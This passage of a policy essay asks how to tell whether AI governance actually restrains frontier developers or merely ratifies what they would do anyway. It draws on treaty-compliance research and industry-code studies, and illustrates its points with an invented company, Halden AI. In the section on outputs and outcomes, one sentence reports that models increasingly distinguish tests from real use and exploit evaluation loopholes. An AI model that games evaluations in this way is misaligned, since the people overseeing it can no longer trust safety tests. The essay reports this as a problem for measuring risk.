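# Evidence standards for judging whether AI governance restrains frontier developers

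## The patchwork and the claim that it restrains developers

Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 governments have worried openly that these models could help a novice make a biological weapon, help criminals break into computer systems, or act in ways that nobody can control. No world authority licenses or inspects the companies. Governance is instead a patchwork of summits, government testing institutes, codes of practice, laws and the companies' own safety policies, which different people set up at different times for overlapping purposes. Scholars of international relations prefer the term "regime complex", and Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, sees something like one in today's "nascent and partially overlapping governance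 arrangements".

In spring 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency for superintelligence like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses the proposal but predicts that the world will get "something less elegant", with several institutions each doing part of the job, and so far that prediction has held up well.

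### The four parts

The summits are the best-known part of the patchwork. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. They mainly produce written declarations and promises. At Seoul, a group of companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which include a promise to publish a safety framework. More companies had joined by February 2025. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations don't bind developers to anything. The summits' subject has also widened. The Bletchley declaration stressed "particular safety risks" at the frontier, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Secure and trusted AI is one of seven pillars in the New Delhi declaration, alongside economic growth, science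 and wider access to AI resources. That declaration has the backing of 88 countries and international organisations, according to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Geneva will host the next summit in the series on 21 and 22 June 2027, with a budget of six million francs and the aim of a joint declaration, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). Indian and Swiss officials have already met in Bengaluru to prepare, as The Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026) reports. Separately, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

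Government institutes do the testing. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call it "highly effective" and report that its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. They add that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill, and that its access has come under threat.

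The American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Department declared that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to CAISSI, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). NIST's official account of the office's work, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers and testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also lists guarding against "burdensome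 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the office helps restrain developers.

By November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

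The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and incident reporting for frontier developers, both back their duties with fines. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it meets duties in the Act. Governments have recently loosened requirements as well as added them. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the EU delayed the Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, even as its transparency rules took effect in August. In the United States, Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. The safety pact he proposed to the leading companies in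 September is also voluntary.

That leaves the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They conclude that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements.

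### The case for many centres, and the case against

Defenders of the patchwork claim that these overlapping bodies can hold a frontier developer back even though none of them is in charge. They call this polycentric governance, meaning governance by many centres, and often cite Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage fisheries and shared water. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites her work as proof that governments, private actors and civil society can manage a common resource together, and suggests that a networked arrangement "may well be better suited" to AI than a hierarchy. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding the distributed landscape "rather than consolidating global AI governance". *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that jurisdictions trying different rules will find good ones sooner, and that "dispersed veto points" make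 it harder for any one interest to manipulate the whole. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the workable answer as "several partly independent centres, each with its own lever, watching one another".

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister promoting the Geneva summit, would go further and leave most of the rule-making to the companies. He thinks it is a good sign that the big American firms have themselves chosen to slow down. He points out in Blick that a firm whose product does grave damage also ruins its own reputation.

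Much of this defends something other than restraint. Wider participation, compatible rules and faster learning are all good, but a developer could accept all of them without giving up a single release. The argument from veto points does bear on restraint, but it needs somebody to hold a veto, and the American order of June 2026 creates no such power. The US government did put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in summer 2026, as Tanner and colleagues mention, but that was one government using its own power and can't reasonably be credited to the summits. Even *Who Can Say No?* grants that an agreement among the laboratories does not bind them and that "nobody can slow them down". Its proposal for many centres is largely about what each could do on its own.

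Three weeks after the Bletchley summit, AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) criticised the legitimacy that world leaders had lent to the event. "Safety washing", modelled on "greenwashing", means gaining a reputation for safety without the conduct to match. In a July 2026 dialogue summarised by Tanner and colleagues, policy experts had similar doubts about newer bodies. They described a Chinese-led AI organisation as more for show than a source of clear commitments, and they expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One speaker still saw a use for the UN as "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating bodies that already exist.

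The most detailed complaint is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report finds that frontier models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of a power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a release.

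But such a regulator would be one more centre in the patchwork. The committee objects to bodies without powers, and a believer in polycentric governance could agree with nearly all of its report. Whether there should be one authority or many is separate from whether any authority can make a developer act against its wishes, and the two sides often misunderstand each other because they confuse these questions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) separated them in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*. They thought that a central body might do better or worse than many scattered ones depending on its design, and warned that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They wrote that, in the meantime, somebody should monitor the fragmented arrangement to see whether it was "self-organising or simply inadequate".

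It has proved hard to observe whether the patchwork restrains developers, because it could produce much the same visible activity, such as more summits, institutes and frameworks, whether or not it restrains them.

### Restraint and ratification

The same problem arises with a single decision by one company. The patchwork restrains a developer when it causes the developer to do something burdensome or give up something it wanted. If a commitment records what the developer already did or would have done anyway, that is ratification.

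An invented company, Halden AI, pledges to let a government institute test its next model. It releases the model on 24 March, three weeks later than reporters had expected, and says it used the extra time for safety testing. This would be restraint if the managers had meant to release on 3 March, but the institute found that the model gave real help with cyberattacks and the company lost three weeks of sales while it fixed the fault. It would be ratification if the managers had settled on 24 March back in January because a data centre would not be ready sooner, and the testing simply took place during that wait. An outsider would see the same pledge, date and announcement in both cases. Halden's launch calendar from January would help greatly to show which one happened, but companies seldom publish their launch calendars.

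Ratification does not require anyone to lie. In the second version, the pledge doesn't explain the date, even though Halden kept it and the institute's staff did their tests and might have found something.

Real cases are similarly ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Safeguards take work and can irritate customers, so adding them looks like restraint. But a company might also add them because it fears lawsuits or bad headlines, or because its own scientists insist, without any influence from a summit or institute.

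Company frameworks make the problem worse. A framework is part of the patchwork, and so a possible cause of the developer's behavior, but it is also the developer's own statement of what it intended to do. We would therefore expect the developer's behavior to match the framework even if the framework had no influence. The developer can also revise the text. If it raises an inconvenient threshold before any model reaches it, the developer has complied with its framework throughout without being restrained by it.

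Outsiders also cannot easily check developers' conduct, because what the public knows of it comes largely from documents the companies wrote. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told British MPs they would not release unsafe models, yet the committee's evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The experts at the July dialogue worried that they could see little of how the laboratories manage risk internally beyond the published frameworks and model cards (the descriptions that companies issue with their models).

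Frameworks may still do some good. An employee who can point to a written rule has a better chance of winning an argument with a manager in a hurry. But showing that this happened would require evidence from outside the framework, such as a decision that put the company at some disadvantage and that people involved say would have gone the other way without the rule.

### Outputs, outcomes and impact

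The effects of governance can be divided into outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are the documents and bodies that governance produces, such as the New Delhi declaration, CAISSI and the 12 frameworks of 2025. An outcome is a change in somebody's conduct, and impact is a reduction in risk. When staff at the British institute find a vulnerability in an unreleased model, their finding is an output. If the developer fixes it before release, and would not otherwise have done so, the fix is an outcome. If fewer attackers succeed as a result, that is impact.

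Any of these can occur without the next. The 88 endorsements of the New Delhi declaration show that it is popular, but they don't show whether any developer altered a plan. A developer may also change its conduct without reducing the risk. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a company could spend an extra month on testing, at real cost, and still miss the danger.

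The claim that the patchwork restrains developers is about outcomes, meaning changes in what developers decide to do. Outputs are easy to count but can't settle it, since a government can found an institute or a company can publish a policy without any developer changing course. Impact matters most in the end, but nobody can yet measure it well. The worst of the feared harms have not happened, and evidence about AI risks arrives more slowly than the models improve, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Tanner and colleagues note that the UN's scientific panel on AI plans a brief on how well governance instruments work. The panel will face the same difficulty. With outcomes, there is at least a decision to examine, including its date, what the company gave up, if anything, and the reasons for it, which somebody at the company knows.

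## Theory: compliance is not effectiveness

The simplest way to examine a company's decision is to compare it with what the company promised. If the two match, the company has complied, and an outsider can often check this without knowing anyone's private intentions. But compliance doesn't show whether the company would have done the same thing without the promise. Effectiveness is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done otherwise. In the 1990s and 2000s, political scientists debated how much one can infer about a treaty's effectiveness from states' compliance with it. Most of their reasoning also applies to AI companies.

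### Promises that are easy to keep

Scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young found that states mostly keep their treaties, even though those that break them face little punishment. They attributed the remaining breaches to vague wording, governments that lacked the means to comply, and economic or social changes outside anyone's control. If they were right, treaties needed better dispute settlement, more openness and more help for struggling governments, and could largely do without sanctions.

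Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states usually comply with treaties but argued that this does not show the treaties are effective. States choose which treaties to write, and they rarely work hard to negotiate ones they expect to break. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean either that states will keep any promise they make or that they make only promises they find easy to keep, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

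"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" uses a story about school orchestras to illustrate the mistake of treating compliance as proof of effectiveness. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds about as few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can learn very little from her count about the effect of the cuts.

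Downs and colleagues use "depth" to describe how demanding a treaty is. In principle, depth is the share of the possible benefits of perfect cooperation that an agreement captures. That is hard to work out, so in practice they define it as how far a treaty requires states to "depart from what they would have done in its absence". They suggest estimating what states would have done either from their behaviour at the time of signing or by projecting forward the trend of earlier years. The two methods can give very different results. If a company tested its last three models for one, two and three weeks, and then promises four weeks for the next, the promise adds a week by the first method and nothing by the second.

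A model of two states that trade with each other shows why deep treaties might be rare. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better still by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the agreed cuts get bigger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. States are deterred from cheating by the prospect that their partner will abandon the deal for a while. In the paper's numerical example, where both tariffs start at 100 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent, but in general deeper agreements need heavier punishment. States that can't or won't punish each other will tend to write shallow agreements and comply with them.

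The paper's historical evidence mostly fits its theory. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, their enforcement became tougher too. States had used authorised sanctions only once under the old system, but the new World Trade Organization made approval of retaliation almost automatic. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was ambitious but had no such enforcement mechanism, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan cheated more seriously and often in secret.

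The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are awkward cases because they required large cuts without any strong means of enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the estimate of what Moscow would have done without them is based on a Soviet political system that was disappearing. They may well be right, but the reply is very convenient, since almost any deep treaty can be made to look shallow by revising the guess about what would have happened without it.

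The theory also depends on the parties having something to gain by cheating. If most regulation were a matter of coordination, like agreeing which side of the road to drive on, the argument "fizzles", in the paper's word. Some AI commitments are matters of coordination, such as a common format for incident reports, which suits everybody once enough companies use it. Holding back a finished model while a rival releases one is much closer to the tariff case, and promises of that kind are the ones that would restrain a frontier developer. Since most of the patchwork has no penalties, the theory predicts that companies will mostly make shallow promises and will often break the deep ones.

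### Broken promises that change behaviour

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, treats compliance and effectiveness as separate quantities, either of which can be high while the other is low. International whaling quotas are his example of high compliance but almost no effect. For most of the quotas' history, governments set the total at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway, so compliance looked nearly perfect, although the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures. Compliance can also be accidental. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states met many of their environmental obligations perfectly because their factories had stopped producing and therefore stopped polluting.

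Speed limits are the reverse case. Most drivers exceed them but still drive more slowly than they would without a limit. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months, though some of them may have come from other states to drive fast. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet American Clean Air Act standards, but its air has improved. In the late 1980s ozone there could exceed the limit on 180 days a year, and by 1999 the estimate was below 60. Raustiala grants that other factors contributed to the improvement, but few people would say that the law had no effect.

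Both of these are domestic laws, which a majority can impose on people who dislike them. Treaties need the consent of the governments they bind, so he expects governments to set standards they can comfortably meet. A company's own safety framework is a more extreme case, since the company needs nobody else to agree to the wording. We should therefore expect the voluntary parts of AI governance to contain more rules that are easy to meet, like whaling quotas, than rules that are often broken but still change behaviour, like speed limits.

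*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) argues that scholars have become too reluctant to treat compliance as evidence that a law works, and too quick to conclude that a law is useless because it was broken. Meyer calls a law effective if the state would have behaved differently without it, and sets out the four combinations of compliance and effectiveness. The table illustrates them with Halden AI, the invented company from the previous section.

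| | Halden behaves differently because of the promise | Halden behaves as it would have anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden keeps the promise** | It had planned to let anyone download its new model. It promises a government not to, and keeps the model on its own servers. | It promises to publish a safety framework that its staff had already written and scheduled for release, and publishes it. |
| **Halden breaks the promise** | It promises outside testers eight weeks with the model and gives them five. Without the promise it would have given them one. | It promises to report serious incidents within 15 days. It reports none, just as before. |

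A scorecard that recorded only whether Halden kept its commitments would give full marks to the top row and none to the bottom, ranking the framework Halden would have published anyway above four additional weeks of testing.

Meyer offers several reasons why a broken commitment might still have an effect. Governments sometimes join a treaty to constrain their successors, who then comply badly but still behave better than they would have otherwise. Campaigners and courts can use a human rights treaty against a government that is violating it. Some environmental treaties are more lenient toward states that try and fall short than toward states that don't try, which rewards partial effort. States also break rules to renegotiate them, which at least means they care what the rules are.

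Some of this could apply to an AI company. A cautious chief executive might make a public promise because she expects a less cautious successor, and employees could later quote it to him. But the essay is mainly an argument about what is possible and does not measure how often broken treaties have such effects. Anyone who claims that a broken AI promise did some good still has to show what the company would have done without it, as with a promise the company kept.

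### Do commitments change those who sign, or only sort them?

The companies that sign a commitment may be the ones that already intended to behave well, a problem known as selection. They could then behave better than companies that don't sign even if the commitment had no effect. The best-known dispute about how to separate selection from a commitment's effect concerns an obscure monetary rule.

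States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade and services. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other states to impose such restrictions, after allowing for various economic differences. She argued that signing makes breaking the promise more damaging to a government's reputation.

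von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. The raw difference is huge. Signatories had restrictions in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in about 76 per cent. But the change in behaviour came largely before the signature. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years beforehand. The IMF's procedure helps to explain this, because its officials usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions.

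Some causes of both signing and good behaviour are hard to measure, such as how firmly a government believes in open markets. von Stein therefore estimated three equations together. Leaving out the constants, they are:

- *z* = *wγ* + *μ*, for how inclined a state is to sign;
- *y*ₛ = *x*ₛ*β*ₛ + *ε*ₛ, for how inclined a signatory is to impose restrictions;
- *y*ₙ = *x*ₙ*β*ₙ + *ε*ₙ, for how inclined a non-signatory is to impose them.

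Here *w* and *x* are factors she could measure, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, *γ* and *β* are their weights, and *μ* and *ε* contain everything unmeasured. If *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated, states unusually keen to sign are also unusually unlikely to impose restrictions, for reasons nobody has measured. In an ordinary regression, the effect of those reasons would then look like an effect of signing. She found a correlation of −0.53 for signatories and −0.34 for non-signatories, though the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

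She then took an average non-signatory and predicted its behaviour twice, once with the equation for non-signatories and once as if it had signed. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing made it 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back. By the second year, her method showed almost no effect, while the ordinary method showed one of 23 points. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because reaching the point of signing takes so much effort that only governments that intend to comply do it.

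In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) pointed out that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If breaking a treaty harms the government that breaks it, mostly governments that expect to comply will sign, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. Even a sincere government may later face an unforeseen crisis, and having signed may then give it a reason to keep complying. They also argued that good behaviour before signing could be an effect of the treaty, because a government that intends to sign has reason to prepare.

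Their statistical objections are more damaging. von Stein had included a variable marking the years after signature, which necessarily identifies signatories perfectly. Simmons and Hopkins showed that her kind of model then has no valid solution, even though software may still print one. They also found that most of the gap between the two studies came from different ways of allowing for the passage of time, and little of it from selection. When they used her method of handling time in the original analysis, with no correction for selection, the effect of signing a year after the last restriction was 12.4 points, compared with 12.9 in her model with the correction.

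They then tried to match each country that signed with one that had not signed but had a similar record over the preceding four years, including its restrictions, economy and policies on trade and capital. They found good partners for between 42 and 47 of 66 signings. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their partners to have restrictions. The margin of error is very wide, from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and for the year of signing the range includes zero.

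I would not call either side the winner, and better arithmetic cannot settle their central disagreement. Matching makes countries alike only in what the researchers measured. Simmons and Hopkins used open capital markets and membership of the world trade system as signs of a government's political will, and they admit they had to assume that nothing important was missing. Von Stein's method allows for missing causes, but it requires strong assumptions about their statistical distribution. They also disagree about how to count improvements before signature. Von Stein reads them as a sign of selection, while Simmons and Hopkins think they may be part of the treaty's effect. They add that the improvement was much smaller among the signatories they could match, a change from about 70 to 66 per cent.

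The problem is worse with AI companies. The IMF studies covered more than a hundred countries and thirty years of records. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and those that refuse to sign something usually differ from the signatories in obvious ways, so neither technique helps much. Screening may not work well either. IMF members generally had to lift their restrictions before they could sign, whereas a company can sign a summit declaration first and decide later how much to do about it, so its signature reveals little about its intentions.

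### Putting a number on effectiveness

Researchers on environmental treaties have tried to turn effectiveness into a number. Arild Underdal proposed in 1992 that one should compare what happens under a regime (a set of rules and institutions on some subject) both with what would have happened without it and with the best result that the parties could have achieved. He kept these as two separate measures. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, later combined them in a single ratio, building on work they had published in 1999:

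E = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime)

The denominator is all the improvement that was possible, and the numerator is the part the regime achieved. A score of 0 means the regime changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved all the possible improvement. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, call the ratio and Underdal's earlier pair of measures the Oslo-Potsdam solution.

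Suppose Halden promises outside testers two weeks with its next model and gives them three, when eight would have been best for everybody. Halden has fully complied. E measures how much of the available improvement the promise produced. If Halden would have given two weeks without the promise, E is (3 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 1/6. If it would have given only one, E is 2/7. If it had always intended to give three, E is 0. The promise, the conduct and the optimum are the same in all three cases, so E varies only with the time Halden would have given without the promise, which no outsider has seen.

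The score can be negative, because a commitment can do harm by making a low standard seem sufficient. For example, if Halden had intended to give four weeks, but its managers cut this to three because the promise made two weeks look respectable, E would be −1/4.

The optimum also matters. With a baseline of two weeks, lowering the optimum from eight weeks to four raises E from 1/6 to 1/2. But if E is 0, changing the optimum leaves it at 0. The ideal length of testing therefore affects how impressed we should be by a change in Halden's conduct, but we need the baseline to tell whether its conduct changed at all.

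Oran Young, one of the scholars who had reported the good news about compliance, objected to both of the score's unobserved quantities. Hovi and colleagues describe his criticisms and reply to them. The theoretical version of the score uses a Nash equilibrium as its no-regime baseline, meaning a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Young pointed out that there may be several such equilibria, and Hovi and colleagues agreed. He also thought that this baseline assumes the worst about how states behave without a regime, and so exaggerates what regimes achieve. They answered that states may cooperate to some degree even in an equilibrium, particularly if they care about more than material gain. Young also objected that game theory leaves out forces such as technology and population growth. They accepted this, but thought the same was true of practically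 every theory in political science.

In practice, researchers have often asked experts to estimate the baseline, and Young doubted that experts could do it reliably. He also called the optimum "an essentially contested concept", which is certainly true of AI, where a biosecurity specialist and a customer waiting for the model are unlikely to agree on eight weeks. He worried too that the score leaves out both side effects and benefits such as a better understanding of the problem. Responding to the revised version in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) still found much to recommend in the idea, but said that it had not solved the problems with the baseline and the optimum. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, added that the score does not deal adequately with time. This is a serious gap for AI, because eight weeks may be ample for this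 year's model but far too short for the next.

I think the formula is more useful for making assumptions explicit than for measuring effectiveness. Anyone who claims that a commitment worked has assumed some value for the baseline, and to use the formula they have to write that value down. Reporting the score for each of a range of plausible baselines is more honest than reporting a single figure.

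### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Critics say the signatories already had every measure it lists. If they are right, the accord's depth at signing was zero by the simpler of the two estimates that Downs and colleagues proposed. In that case, we could not judge from perfect compliance over the following year whether the accord worked.

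But the accord has one text and six signatories, each with its own baseline. The clause on auditors requires nothing new of Anthropic if the company already had an outside auditor with real access to its work and meant to keep it. The same clause would be deep for xAI if xAI had no such auditor and no plan to appoint one. That is plausible, because the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, graded xAI well below Anthropic in its 2025 AI Safety Index, though a low overall grade doesn't show which measures were missing. OpenAI, Google and Meta each need the same examination, measure by measure. Nvidia differs because it earns most of its money from chips, so it might have to change its procedures considerably and still give up very little. A clause could therefore be deep for Nvidia without restraining it much.

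The critics' claim also depends on what counts as having a measure. The term "external auditor" covers both someone who reads the company's published policy once a year and someone who can inspect training runs and interview staff. If the accord lets each company choose which kind to use, all six can comply without changing anything, and the clause is shallow even for a company with a poor record. A minimum standard would require the companies below it to change.

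A company may not keep a measure it has today, and audits are tempting to cut when a rival is ahead. If one of the six would have dropped its auditor in 2027 but keeps it because of the accord, the accord has changed that company's behaviour, even though nothing visible has happened. The critics would miss this effect because they compare the accord with what the companies were doing when they signed. The same comparison can also overstate the accord's effect. If a company was about to appoint its first auditor anyway, its promise to do so would seem deep when it was shallow.

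Testing the claim properly requires knowing when each company adopted each measure, how much the measure covered, and what the company planned to do next. Auditor contracts and board minutes from before 29 September would provide much of this information. Without them, the most useful company to watch is the one that had the furthest to go, which may be xAI, judging by its grade. If xAI appoints an auditor with real powers soon after signing, the accord becomes a serious candidate for the cause, though pressure from investors or customers could produce the same appointment. If it doesn't, either the text was too loose to require such an auditor or xAI broke a promise that nobody was going to enforce.

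## Studies of older treaties and industry codes

Nobody can observe what xAI would have done without the White House accord. Researchers who study pollution treaties and industry codes have the same problem, and over the past thirty years they have developed several ways to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They compare a code's members with firms that stayed outside it, compare countries' records from before and after a treaty, average results over many treaties, or trace the documents behind a single decision. These methods have produced a few solid results and some long disagreements.

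### Members against non-members

The closest precedent for the companies' safety frameworks is probably Responsible Care, a code that the American chemical industry wrote for itself. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in October 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that they appear in industries that citizens and governments regard as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

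Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions target. Members set their own goals, assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. A company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. A board member of the association described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

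Some scholars thought that such a code could work without penalties, because executives dislike embarrassment in front of peers and companies learn from one another. Many economists expected heavy polluters to join the code to deflect criticism and then do little. King and Lenox tested both predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The code had 130 participating companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

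They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Next they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. Finally, they estimated an equation for how much each company's score improved from one year to the next:

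improvement = *xβ* + *δ* × member + *ε*

Here *x* contains traits such as the company's size, fame and starting level of pollution, *β* contains their weights, and *ε* is everything unmeasured. *δ* is the difference between members and otherwise similar non-members. Its estimate was −0.045, with a standard error of 0.014, so members improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement.

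King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any lasting difference between companies that the equation had missed. The estimate was again negative, at −0.070, but its standard error of 0.040 means the true figure could be zero. Only the few companies whose membership changed can contribute to this comparison. So there is fairly strong evidence that members did no better, but only weak evidence that they did worse.

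Compared with the years before the code, the yearly rate of improvement from 1990 was about 11 percentage points higher among non-members and about 2 points higher among members. The code may have sheltered its members from criticism, so that they relaxed. It may also, as King and Lenox suggest, have turned the attention of campaigners and regulators towards the companies outside it. If so, the code helped to clean up the industry mainly through firms that never adopted it, and comparing members with non-members would wrongly suggest that it failed. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme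 with outside verification.

The IMF's Article VIII attracted governments that had already reformed, but Responsible Care attracted companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry, as well as larger and better known. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this as adverse selection, in which poor performers join to improve their image. Comparing pollution levels alone would have suggested that the code made companies dirty. Researchers therefore need to check the direction of selection each time, and cannot safely assume that those who sign an AI commitment are the careful ones.

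King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's code with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators run to inspect one another. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the institute, credits it with large safety gains. The institute twice gave its assessments of members to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The comparison suggests that an industry body works better when a regulator backs it, but there are only two cases, and nuclear operators also faced little competition. AI developers are as few as nuclear operators were, but they compete fiercely.

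### Correcting for who joins

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each party to cut its emissions of sulphur, which drifts across borders and falls as acid rain, by at least 30 per cent from their 1980 level by 1993 (UN Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 1985). All the parties complied, but Britain and Poland, both large polluters, had not signed.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to separate the protocol's effect from existing differences between countries that chose to join and those that did not. They found that countries that ratified had reduced their emissions significantly, but the protocol itself had "no discernible effect". A country already on course for a 30 per cent cut could ratify without doing anything more. France, for instance, was replacing oil and coal power stations with nuclear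 ones for reasons unrelated to acid rain.

Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, approached the same problem with a method called difference-in-difference. It takes the change among countries that signed and subtracts the change among countries that did not. Suppose emissions in the signatory countries fell by 1 per cent a year before the protocol and 5 per cent a year afterwards, while elsewhere the rate went from 1 to 2 per cent. The method credits the protocol with three of the four additional points. Their data covered 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002, and for one protocol their equation is:

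Δ*Y* = *g* + *δD* + *β*Δ*X* + Δ*v*

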